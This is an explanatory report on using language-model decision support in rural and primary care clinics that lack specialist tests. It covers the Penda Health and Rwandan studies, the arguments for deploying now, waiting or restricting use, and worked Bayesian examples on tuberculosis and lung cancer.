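# Language-model decision support in rural and primary care when specialist tests are unavailable

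## Primary care without specialist tests, and how language-model advice reaches it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient during care. Such programs go back to the 1970s, and most have run on rules that experts wrote by hand, such as a reminder to check for dehydration if a child has diarrhoea. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, developers have also built them on large language models, systems that take in ordinary text and produce text in reply. Unlike a rule, which covers only the condition someone wrote it for, a language model will respond to a description of nearly any complaint.

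That breadth suits primary care, where one clinician may see a feverish infant and a man with chest pain in the same hour. It appeals most in clinics far from a hospital, where clinicians often have no senior colleague to ask and no way to order a CT scan. Lacking the scan gives them a reason to want a second opinion, but it also means nobody can easily find out whether that opinion was right. People disagree about whether the tools belong in such clinics yet, and much of the disagreement depends on practical facts about who works there and what they can test.

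### Who provides the care

In much of the world, the first clinician a patient sees is not a doctor. In Kenya, clinical officers deliver most primary care. They complete three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, then manage acute and chronic illness in patients of all ages, often without a doctor present (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). At a rural Nigerian post, the only provider is often a community health extension worker, who holds a three-year diploma and has trained for basic and preventive care. India relies on more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists, community health workers who look after roughly 25 million pregnant women in rural areas, according to the *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) from PATH, a global health nonprofit.

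Rich countries have a similar problem. A general practitioner working alone in a remote district has a medical degree but may be hours from the nearest scanner. *The Diagnostic Evolution of Haematological Neoplasms*, a review of how doctors diagnose blood cancers, notes that rural and non-academic centres in high-income countries report difficulties much like those of poorer countries, including later diagnosis and too few specialised tests and staff. But the remote practitioner can usually refer a patient and expect the test to happen, and has years more training to help them notice wrong advice.

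### What they can and cannot test

More than half of the world's population lacks basic diagnostic services, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026). Most writers still quote a slightly lower figure from 2021, when the Lancet Commission on Diagnostics, a group of 25 experts from 16 countries, estimated that 47% of people had limited or no access (Medical Xpress, *Half of the global population lack access to basic diagnostics*, 2021). The two figures are too close to show a trend. Because both cover basic tests, such as those for diabetes, HIV or syphilis in pregnancy, they understate how many people lack specialist tests such as CT scans.

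Access to diagnostic tests is worst in primary care. Fleming, Horton and colleagues found in *The Lancet Commission on diagnostics* that only about 19% of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries can get even the simplest tests in primary care, excluding tests for HIV and malaria. Imaging is essentially absent outside hospitals.

In *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries*, Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2021) used national surveys of 8,512 health facilities from 2004 to 2018. They counted a test as available only if staff said they did it and a surveyor saw the equipment in working order, or if the facility kept records of sending samples elsewhere. Median availability across the tests each kind of facility should have was 19.1% in the most basic facilities, which had trained staff but no doctor or nurse, 49.2% in primary care facilities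 with a doctor or nurse, and 68.4% in hospitals. Only 1.2% of primary care facilities had ultrasound. Only 6.1% of hospitals had CT, so referring a patient to hospital often did not get them a scan. Availability was lower in thinly populated regions, but only among the most basic facilities. These surveys are old, and availability in primary care had improved between rounds in the four countries with repeat surveys.

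More recent studies also show that availability varies by type of test. *Facility readiness and determinants of malaria test-before-treat implementation in public health facilities* covers 418 facilities in the Nigerian states of Kaduna and Kano. All of them reported having rapid malaria tests, which are single-use kits that need no machine, but only 69 of the 317 rural facilities (22%) had a microscope service. *Diagnostic completeness* reports that fewer than a tenth of primary health facilities in rural Tanzania and Uganda can do basic microbiology, the laboratory work that identifies which germ is causing an infection. *Evaluating the nationwide availability of essential diagnostics for tuberculosis* found that in every Indian state it examined, fewer than half of the surveyed facilities had working X-ray.

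Access to laboratory tests varies. *A qualitative evaluation of access to essential laboratory services for communicable diseases* reports that about 70% of Malaysia's primary care clinics have laboratory services, and that China's lower-tier facilities can send samples to a county or city laboratory and read the results electronically within 12 to 48 hours. Where clinicians have neither a laboratory nor a courier, they treat the disease they suspect without confirming it, which Harvard Medical School's *Working in the Dark* calls presumptive treatment.

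The resources of one clinic network in Nairobi are documented unusually precisely. Korom and colleagues, from Nairobi County, OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health, asked physicians around the world to judge the quality of care in Penda's clinics, so they had to tell them what a clinician there could reasonably order. The main entries on their list are given below.

| In the clinic, cheap and quick | Costly, slow or limited | Only elsewhere, by referral |
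|---|---|---|
| Full blood count, blood glucose, urine and stool tests | Liver, hormone and metabolic blood tests | CT and MRI |
| Tests for malaria, HIV, strep throat and pregnancy | Cancer markers, cultures, genetic tests for germs | Specialist doctors |
| Abdominal ultrasound | X-ray, transvaginal ultrasound | Ear and eye examination with an otoscope or ophthalmoscope |

Most of the clinics had no chest X-ray, and the physicians were told not to mark clinicians down for not ordering one. Bronchoscopy is not on the list. Even so, Penda's clinics are well supplied by the standards of the region. They are urban, have a laboratory and a pharmacy on site, and can provide ultrasound on demand, which almost no primary care facility in the ten-country surveys could offer. A rural post is likely to have some of what is in the left-hand column and little of the rest.

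### What the missing tests would settle

A clinician facing an undiagnosed patient works with a differential diagnosis: the list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, ideally with how likely each one is. Questions and a physical examination produce the list and put it in a rough order. For many complaints that is enough. For others two conditions near the top feel the same to the patient and look the same from outside, and only a test can separate them. (How far a result should shift the odds, and when to treat without one, is a matter of probability.)

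Imaging shows structures inside the body. A man who wakes with a weak arm and slurred speech has probably had a stroke, but a blocked artery and a burst one can cause the same weakness, and no bedside examination reliably tells them apart. A CT scan usually can, within minutes. This guides treatment because a clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with a blockage but kill one with a bleed. Ultrasound can show whether a pregnancy is in the womb or in a fallopian tube, where it may rupture. MRI shows soft tissue, such as the spinal cord, in finer detail.

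An image often doesn't show the cause of an abnormality. A shadow in the upper lung, for example, may be tuberculosis, an old scar or cancer.

A biomarker is a measurable substance or genetic feature, in blood, urine or tissue, that is associated with a particular process in the body. Troponin, a protein, leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, so it can reveal a heart attack in someone with vague chest pain and a normal heart tracing. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, which can go on for years before the patient feels anything. Many blood markers for cancer are less decisive because they also rise in harmless conditions, and doctors mostly use them to monitor cancers they have already diagnosed. Markers in the tumour can be more useful, since some of them indicate which drug will work, but testing for them requires a tumour sample.

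Bronchoscopy is one of the main ways to get a tissue or fluid sample from the lung. A doctor passes a thin tube with a camera through the nose or mouth into the airways, inspects them, and takes some tissue or washes out some fluid. The tissue lets a pathologist tell whether the shadow on the scan is cancer and, if so, which type. The fluid may show which germ is responsible when a patient cannot cough up anything to test. Bronchoscopy can also find and remove an object that a child has inhaled. It requires sedation, a trained operator and a laboratory to read the samples, so primary care clinics cannot be expected to offer it. In rural areas, the hospital that does offer it may also be out of reach.

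The tests also depend on one another. Without an X-ray, clinicians can't see the shadow on the patient's lung, so they don't know there is anything to sample. They see a man with a long cough and some weight loss, and can narrow the differential diagnosis only by testing his sputum for tuberculosis.

### How a model turns typed text into a suggestion

A language model is a large mathematical function that developers have adjusted, using an enormous body of text, to predict what comes next in a text. When a clinician types a description of a patient, the software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further so that it continues the text with a helpful answer, and many current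 models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Some products also search the medical literature and add what they find to the text the model is given.

A model replies "consider tuberculosis" because its training made those words probable given the description it received. That training included a great deal of medicine, and models now often do better than physicians on written test cases. But a model working from typed text has only that text to go on, whereas a doctor on the telephone can at least hear the patient's breathing.

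Penda's tool is one example, and Korom and colleagues published its instructions in full. Each request began a new conversation with the model. At the treatment stage, the last one, the model received only the patient's age, sex, vital signs, body measurements and main complaint, along with the clinician's notes, any test results, the diagnosis, the medicines and referrals, and any recorded pregnancy or similar history.

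Korom and colleagues' physician reviewers judged that, for visits by clinicians who did not have the tool, 69% of the notes lacked key details of the history and 45% lacked an examination of the relevant part of the body. These were short visits in busy clinics, so the clinicians may well have asked some of those questions without writing down the answers. If the notes do not mention weight loss, the model's input is the same whether the patient denied it or nobody asked. These figures are from urban clinics, and there is no obvious reason to think that a health worker alone in a rural post, with a queue outside, writes more.

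The text also has to include facts about the clinic. Penda specified in its instructions that the model was advising clinical officers in Nairobi and should not count a test as missing if only a larger facility would normally do it. Penda was still adjusting the wording in the first weeks of use, partly to keep the tool from requesting tests its clinics did not have. A general-purpose chatbot has none of this information unless the user supplies it.

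PATH cites tests in which GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Penda also used, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and the gap may have narrowed. PATH also describes a problem that looks harder to fix. Health workers mix languages in a single phrase, such as "blood pressure low hai", and software that misreads the phrase passes on the wrong symptom.

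### A chatbot to ask, or a reviewer in the record

The advice reaches clinicians in two main ways. One is through a chatbot, where the clinician decides when to ask and what to type. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 doctors in the United States and the Netherlands who already used chatbots this way, and help with a differential diagnosis was among the most frequent uses. One Dutch doctor was seeing a very sick 60-year-old woman and had no idea what was wrong. With her consent, he described the case to a model, which suggested a rare systemic disease, and his reference book supported the suggestion. Another used a chatbot where he would previously have phoned a hospital specialist, or written to one and waited a couple of days for a reply.

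A lone rural clinician would understandably want the same, but the interviews are weak evidence that it would work as well for them. Super and colleagues recruited only doctors who had used the tools, a third of whom had a significant role or special expertise in information technology, and did not systematically record who worked in rural practice. A community health worker reading the same reply also may not provide the same safeguard as a doctor who can look up a rare disease and recognise it. The SMARThealth GPT project is building a chatbot for one group of community health workers, India's rural health activists, to answer questions about pregnancy in Hindi and Telugu from a fixed set of guidelines.

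At set points in the visit, a language model built into the medical record automatically reads what the clinician has entered and comments if something looks wrong. Penda has tried both on-request and automatic review. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, ran when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second runs in the background of every visit and interrupts only for problems it rates as serious.

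The choice between a chatbot and a reviewer affects which mistakes can be caught. A chatbot helps with cases the clinician already finds puzzling, but not when the clinician is confidently wrong and sees no reason to ask. A reviewer can help then, if the error shows in the record. But it needs an electronic record, a reliable connection, and a clinician who types during the visit rather than at the end of the day. A rural post that keeps its notes on paper cannot use a reviewer, so a chatbot on a phone may be the only option.

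### Anchoring and automation bias

Advice can also mislead through anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring means adjusting too little from an early suggestion when other evidence points elsewhere. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

Suppose a clinical officer enters a young woman's fever and headache into a chatbot, which lists malaria first. A rapid malaria test is negative, and the officer notices that the patient's neck is stiff, a warning sign of meningitis. If the officer treats for malaria anyway, reasoning that the test must have missed it, she is anchoring on the first diagnosis and giving the new evidence too little weight. She might have done the same if the idea had come from a colleague or her own first impression. If she instead prescribes malaria treatment as soon as she reads the chatbot's answer, without testing or examining the neck,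 because the tool is usually right, she shows automation bias, using the answer as a substitute for evidence.

Anchoring and automation bias need different remedies. A clinician prone to anchoring may do better to write down her own differential diagnosis before looking at the model's. To counter automation bias, the clinic has to make sure that clinicians check the model's advice at all, but they may have little to check it against when the decisive test is a CT scan in a distant city. The doctors whom Super and colleagues interviewed mostly thought that a model's second opinion protected them from anchoring on their own first idea. That is plausible if a doctor consults the model after forming a view, but one who consults it before examining the patient gets her first idea from the model and could anchor on that.

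## Three views on whether to use these tools now

Whether those risks are worth taking depends partly on what care a patient would get without the tool. If the alternative is an overworked clinician with nobody to ask, some people consider that reason enough to put language models into clinics now. Others want proof that patients end up healthier before the tools spread. A middle position is to use the tools now, but only for tasks that do not depend on a test the clinic lacks.

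Few people hold only one of these views. The Gates Foundation, a large funder of global health work, pays both to deploy the tools and to evaluate them. Two of its staff have also co-written one of the better arguments for keeping the tools close to clinical guidelines.

### Deploy now

Bill Gates, who chairs the foundation, makes this case most fully in *Expanding access to health care through AI* (2026). He starts with the shortage of health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million, and he argues that even the most aggressive hiring and training cannot close the gap in the foreseeable future. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while WHO recommends about four. At its current pace, Rwanda would take 180 years to reach that level.

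Gates adds that the care people receive is often bad enough to kill them. He cites a WHO estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 8.6 million deaths a year from inadequate access to good care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the deaths health care could have prevented in these countries occur among people who had already reached it. If the 60% applies to the 8.6 million, about 5 million people a year die after seeing a health worker who might have saved them. These figures don't show how many of them better advice would have saved. Some died because the clinic had no drug or no way to confirm the diagnosis,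 problems a language model can't fix.

The argument depends mainly on a comparison with current care. A hospital doctor can ask a colleague instead of a model, but Agweyu and colleagues write that Kenya's clinical officers often make complex decisions "without access to senior consultation". For them, a model's advice could be much better than none, even if it would be a poor substitute for a specialist's.

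That holds only if the models are good enough, and their developers think they are. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) states that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and argues that clinics now gain more from fitting a tool into the working day and training people to use it than from waiting for a better model. However, OpenAI sells the model, and it was writing about urban clinics with their own laboratories.

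Advocates also argue that the risk is limited because a person still decides. Gates writes that the tools will support health workers, not replace them, and OpenAI describes Penda's clinicians as "fully in control". For rural care, this is probably the weakest part of the advocates' argument, because a clinician who is free to reject bad advice may still have no way to recognise it.

The last premise is about fairness. Gates thinks people in poorer countries "shouldn't have to wait decades for new technologies to reach them". Speaking in Rwanda in July 2026, he said that if things took their normal course, AI would mostly serve rich countries, which he called "a great injustice" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). On this view, caution also harms the people who already have the least care.

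### The Rwandan study

Some of the best evidence that models are good enough comes from a study of community health workers in Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, recruited 101 of them in four districts outside the capital. After a day's training, the workers used a phone app to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. They were asked to describe the patient's condition and history, what they thought the problem was, what they had done about it, and what they wanted to know. In three weeks they sent in 7,143 questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 because the recording was inaudible, the question did not follow the format, or it left out information a clinician would need. Of the remaining 5,609 questions, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 were about maternal and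 newborn health.

Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered the questions as if they were staffing an advice line for such workers. Five language models answered them as well. Six senior Rwandan doctors rated the answers to a random sample of 524 questions, of which 506 counted in the end, because the raters could not settle their disagreements on the other 18. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eleven measures:

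- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accurate, relevant knowledge
- logical reasoning
- absence of irrelevant content
- absence of important omissions
- how severe any harm from following the answer could be
- how likely such harm was
- clear communication
- understanding of the local context
- freedom from demographic bias

On questions in English, Google's Gemini-2 Flash averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Meditron-70B, an open model built for medicine, scored lowest of the five models, at 3.99. All five outscored the clinicians on every measure. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, with a range of 0.38 to 1.10. The clinicians kept to the point fairly well, but the raters marked them down for leaving out important information. On that measure, the general practitioners averaged 3.38 and the nurses 3.28.

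On the 105 questions tested in Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models lost an average of 0.15 points but still scored above the clinicians. That drop looks milder than the language penalty PATH cites for GPT-4o, though the scales are not comparable. The models in Rwanda also worked from transcripts that linguists had corrected against the recordings, which a live tool would not have.

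An answer from a model cost about a third of a US cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda, which the software splits into more tokens. Rutunda and colleagues paid $5.43 for a general practitioner's answer and $3.80 for a nurse's. They think consulting rates probably inflated those fees, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 500-fold. Checking the model's answers costs far more than generating them, since raters received $9.17 for each question they assessed. If Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers each asked one question every working day, expert review of the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that rate.

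The clinicians in this study took the role of the senior colleague whom a community health worker usually cannot reach, and on paper the models did that job better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a Kenyan study of written cases, had a similar result. The five models used in Rwanda are now well behind the best current ones, which would probably do better still.

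But the raters scored written answers, and nobody examined or followed up a patient. If a worker describes a woman's fever but has not noticed her stiff neck, an answer about malaria could earn full marks from every rater even though she has meningitis. The raters also had to estimate from the text how much harm an answer would do. The nurses had removed about a fifth of the questions, many of them presumably incomplete ones that a tool in daily use would still have to answer.

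Length may account for some of the models' lead. Rutunda and colleagues note that the raters seemed to prefer structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. In their example, a worker asks how to help a distressed woman of 52, weighing 38 kilograms, at a commemoration of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replies in a paragraph that she may have post-traumatic stress disorder and needs a psychiatrist. Gemini's reply has several headed sections, with calming exercises, a reminder to check whether she is hungry, and places to refer her. It gives more useful advice, but a health worker with other people waiting might not read to the end. Gemini also asks what services are available nearby, but the study allowed only one question and one answer, so the worker could not reply.

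These results are more relevant to rural care than most because the questions came from community health workers rather than clinical officers in a city. They don't show whether the workers would follow the advice or whether their patients would recover sooner, and Rutunda and colleagues call for field studies to find out.

### Wait for proof of patient benefit

The case for waiting begins with the lack of testing in the places concerned. Only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). That statement announced Evidence for AI in Health, a US$60 million programme of evaluations that the foundation funds with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Charlotte Watts of Wellcome said there was "limited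 evidence about what interventions can feasibly be integrated" into primary care. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation said "more robust evidence is needed to guide investments and implementation locally".

People who want proof also want it to show that the tools help patients, and good answers are only a step towards that. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, said in the same announcement that success must be measured by "the tangible improvements it brings to people's lives". The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points out that medicine has traditionally judged quality by structures, processes and outcomes, which means roughly what a clinic has, what its staff do, and what happens to the patients. He was urging caution about medical AI in general, in reply to a prediction that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors. The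 Rwandan ratings measure something close to a process. In Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial, a language model improved the clinicians' notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

The premise most specific to clinics without tests is that wrong advice there does harm nobody sees. The man with a long cough and weight loss, discussed earlier, might have lung cancer but be treated for tuberculosis, without confirmation, because a model suggested it. A hospital with bronchoscopy would probably discover the mistake within weeks. In a rural post, he would get worse and perhaps die at home, and an expert who later read his record would find a sensible diagnosis, matching treatment and nothing to object to. Such a review, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), "cannot account for information that the treating provider may have missed". In that study,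 set in Nigeria, reviewers of the notes preferred the plans made with a model's help, while doctors who saw the patients in person found little or no improvement.

Advocates of deployment can reply that the mistakes clinicians make without these tools are just as invisible, and that no one proposes closing clinics until those mistakes are counted. That is a fair point, but a fault in a model could affect patients at every clinic that uses it, while one clinician's bad habit harms only that clinician's patients. Without confirmed diagnoses, the model's fault may also go unnoticed.

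The length of the wait is a bigger difficulty. Hospital admission and death are rare in primary care, so a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The Kenyan trial enrolled fewer than 10,000. Such a trial would also require putting the tool into clinics, so the practical disagreement is less about whether to start than about how fast to expand and whether each expansion is set up to produce evidence. Neither Watts nor Oddershede asked for deployment to stop. NPW took a similar position on a large deployment programme in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026), posted on the forum of HIFA, a health information network, preferring to "evaluate each component solution through rigorous research".

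### Use them only where no missing test matters

The restricted position depends on whether the clinic already has most of what it needs to get the answer right and whether the health worker can check the model's suggestion. For example, a worker can see that a child is having convulsions or cannot drink, both danger signs that call for urgent treatment whatever the cause. The worker can also calculate a drug dose from the child's weight and a table, or compare a treatment plan with the national guideline. It is often clear that a patient is sick enough to refer before anyone knows why. But when a model suggests lung cancer in a clinic without an X-ray, the clinic lacks most of what it needs to make the diagnosis, and the worker cannot check the suggestion.

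Brey and colleagues come closest to this position. They want AI to guide "structured assessment, danger signs, and guideline-aligned next steps tailored to available resources". They favour hybrid systems, in which a language model handles the conversation and rules taken from guidelines supply the clinical logic. A worker could then describe a patient in ordinary words and still get treatment advice based on the guidelines. They favour this design partly because models "can be least safe where need is greatest", since good digital data on the languages, diseases and clinics of poor regions are scarce.

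Brey and colleagues also set five tests, and hold that failing any one should slow a tool's expansion. The tool should help at the clinician's hardest moment, such as a risky decision by a rural nurse who may see more than 70 patients a day. It should work for patients whose records are scattered or missing. The evidence for it should come from routine conditions, with poor connections and few diagnostics. Staff should be able to review and correct its output, and it should protect health workers, not just expose them to blame. The stricter rule that clinics should use the tools for nothing else extends the argument beyond what Brey and colleagues say, and they might well reject it.

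Older programs built on hand-written rules already covered many of these tasks, with modest results. Agweyu and colleagues attribute those results to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routines. A language model could reduce all three problems, so supporters of restricted use are proposing more than a return to checklists.

The main problem with this restriction is that the tasks overlap. Calculating a dose of malaria medicine is arithmetic, but whether to give it depends on a malaria test. Too many referrals would cost families money and take up their time, and the hospital may not have the scanner either. The restriction also rules out help with diagnosis, which may be what a health worker alone needs most. It would also be hard to enforce, since a clinician with a phone can ask a general chatbot any question.

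### Who is deploying them in late 2026

The most prominent programme is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026, about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). They committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028. The programme is starting in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria planned next (Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026). In July 2026 it was still being piloted in Rwanda, and the expansion to 1,000 clinics was still at the planning stage (allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, 2026).

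It is unclear which of the three positions Horizon 1000 will follow. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) mentions help with complex guidelines and paperwork, uses that most advocates of restricted use would accept. The July account also lists better diagnosis as an aim. Rwanda's government wants decision-support tools for its 60,000 community health workers, many of whom would use them in villages.

The best-documented use in live care remains Penda's, in 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county. Rural projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Gates Foundation gave the nonprofit Last Mile Health $315,514 for six months of work on AI-supported decision tools for Ethiopia's health extension workers (*Last Mile Health*, 2025). PATH reports that clinicians who reviewed SMARThealth GPT, India's pregnancy chatbot for rural health activists, found its English answers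 accurate but often in need of more information. In four Ugandan districts, village health teams have piloted an AI system for fever surveillance that mostly agreed with their own judgments (Whitehead, 2026, in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*). The system may not use a language model, and agreement is weak evidence because, without a test, the system and the health worker can both be wrong.

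In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said gains from AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how sound a model's advice is when test results are missing. To justify deploying now, a model given only a short note and a few vital signs must still improve on what the health worker would have done alone. The case for restricted use depends on models doing markedly worse at diagnosis without tests than at dosing or guideline checks. If they handle missing results well, there is much less reason to restrict them.

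Bad advice does little harm if clinicians catch it. Gates and OpenAI both rely on clinicians to do this, so their argument depends on how well those clinicians can spot errors.

Those who would wait base their case on whether patients benefit. A clear benefit in a rural trial would answer most of their objections. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the tool might have no effect or the trial might have been too small to detect one.

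Brey and colleagues warn that without training, supervision and defined accountability, AI can shift liability onto clinicians already under strain. Even a tool that helps most patients will sometimes give wrong advice, and a health worker who could not order a scan may be held responsible for the result.

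## What a missing test does to a diagnosis

A missing test result limits how often an adviser can be right about a patient. This limit can be calculated, and it is the same for a specialist on the telephone as for a language model. Arithmetic also helps to show when a patient should travel to a hospital and when a clinician should simply start treatment.

### One patient and one test

A 55-year-old man who smokes has been coughing for six weeks, has lost weight and now brings up sputum streaked with blood. In this illustrative example, 40% of such men who come to one clinic have tuberculosis, 15% have lung cancer and 45% have one of many other conditions, such as pneumonia or chronic bronchitis. These figures ignore the few men who have both tuberculosis and cancer. The man's pre-test probability of tuberculosis, which is the chance that he has it before the clinician has a given test result,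 is 40%.

The obvious next step is a molecular test, which detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium in sputum. Cochrane's systematic review *How accurate is the Xpert Ultra test for diagnosing tuberculosis* (2025) pools 32 studies of one such test, Xpert Ultra, in 12,529 people. The studies compared it with culture, which means growing the bacterium in a laboratory. Culture was the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition. Xpert Ultra was positive in 90.7% of people with tuberculosis (its sensitivity) and negative in 94.8% of people without it (its specificity).

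A clinician can combine those two figures into a likelihood ratio and apply it to one patient. The likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds that the patient has a condition. The odds are the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it.

Likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.907 ÷ 0.052 = 17.4

Likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.093 ÷ 0.948 = 0.098

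Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

Post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The man's pre-test odds of tuberculosis are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A positive result multiplies them by 17.4 to give 11.6, which is a probability of 92%. A negative result lowers them to 0.065, which is a probability of 6%. Without the test, the probability stays at 40%.

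Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such men, 400 have tuberculosis. The test is positive in 363 of them and in 31 of the 600 men without the disease, so 363 of the 394 men with positive results (92%) have tuberculosis.

A negative result also raises the man's chance of lung cancer from 15% to 23%, because it makes the disease being tested for much less likely. This assumes that the test is wrongly positive equally often in men with cancer and men with other conditions.

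Xpert Ultra needs a machine that many rural clinics lack. WHO's *Tuberculosis* recommends a new class of simpler molecular test that can run on batteries in a clinic without a laboratory, and the first product in the class gives a result in about half an hour. On sputum, its sensitivity is 85.4% and its specificity 97.6%, so a positive result would raise the man's probability of tuberculosis to 96% and a negative one would lower it to 9%. If he cannot cough up sputum, the test can use a tongue swab, and his probability would be 98% after a positive result or 14% after a negative one.

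Any of these tests would be far better than none. But a positive Xpert Ultra result is less convincing if the man has had tuberculosis before. In such patients, Cochrane found a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of only 86.2%, so a positive result would raise his probability of tuberculosis to 80%, not 92%.

### What the tests for cancer would add

For lung cancer, the usual sequence is a chest X-ray, then a CT scan, then a bronchoscopy with biopsy. The table below shows how each test, on its own, would change the man's starting probability of 15%.

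| Test and patients studied | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancer if positive | Cancer if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, symptomatic patients in primary care | 81% | 68% | 31% | 5% |
| Chest X-ray, symptomatic patients in Leeds | 75.4% | 90.2% | 58% | 5% |
| CT, asbestos-exposed people in a screening study | 83% | 78% | 40% | 4% |
| Bronchoscopy, tumour visible in the airway | 88% | 99% (assumed) | 94% | 2% |
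| Bronchoscopy, tumour out of sight | 78% | 99% (assumed) | 93% | 4% |

The first row comes from *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy* (Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead, 2021), which pooled studies of patients with symptoms. The second comes from *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms* (Bradley, Hatton and colleagues, 2020), which followed 8,996 people over 50 in Leeds, England. The two papers agree on what a clear X-ray means but not on what an abnormal one means.

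The CT figures in the table need more caution. *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2025) found little good evidence on how well CT detects lung cancer in primary care patients with symptoms. The figures come from one screening study it reviewed, which counted nodules as small as 2 millimetres. In that study, CT found 83% of the cancers and X-ray found only 33%, although CT looks no better than X-ray in the table.

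The 99% specificity for bronchoscopy is an assumption, based on the fact that a pathologist who sees cancer cells is rarely wrong. The sensitivities come from *Flexible Bronchoscopy and Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer Staging*, but sensitivity varies widely. *The optimal sequence of bronchial brushing and washing* gives a range of 67% to 97% across studies of visible tumours and 36% to 88% for those out of sight. For tumours under 2 centimetres, older guidelines put the sensitivity at 34%, according to Nathani, Inglis and Dincer (2026) in *Bronchoscopy and the Pulmonologist in Contemporary Lung Cancer Care*. Newer systems that guide the instrument through the lung obtain a diagnosis in about 70% of cases where the abnormality is out of sight. *Uniportal VATS for Diagnosis and Staging in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC)* reports a collapsed lung in about 1% of bronchoscopy patients and bleeding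 in 0.6% to 5.4%.

The X-ray rows probably overstate how useful the test would be for this man. Few people in Leeds with a cough have tuberculosis, but in his clinic it is the main suspected cause, and it also causes shadows on the lung. Suppose an X-ray is abnormal in 75% of men with cancer, 75% of men with tuberculosis and 10% of the rest. An abnormal film would then raise his chance of cancer only from 15% to 25%, and his chance of tuberculosis would rise to 66%. CT gives more detail but may not distinguish the two diseases either. *Pulmonary tuberculosis masquerading as a mass cancer lesion* cites a study of 91 patients who had open chest surgery for presumed lung cancer but turned out to have tuberculosis.

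The tests do much more in combination. If his sputum test is negative first, the same abnormal X-ray takes cancer from 23% to 60%. A biopsy that shows cancer then makes the diagnosis nearly certain. If the bronchoscopy finds nothing, his chance of cancer is still about 15%, which is where he started. (Multiplying likelihood ratios like this assumes that the tests don't tend to make the same mistakes in the same patients, and in practice they often do to some extent.)

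### The limit on being right

Without any of these tests, an adviser who has to name one disease should say tuberculosis, and will be right 40% of the time. No adviser can do better from the same findings, assuming no single disease among the "other causes" is more common than tuberculosis.

If 1,000 men all have notes containing exactly these findings, an adviser that has only the notes can't distinguish between them, so it can only give them all the same answer or vary its answers at random. If it names tuberculosis for a fraction *q* of the men and cancer for the rest, it is right in 0.40*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*) of cases. This is highest, at 40%, when it names tuberculosis for every man (*q* = 1). A model with far more medical knowledge may estimate more accurately whether the true proportion with tuberculosis is 40% or 30%, but it can't identify which 400 men have it.

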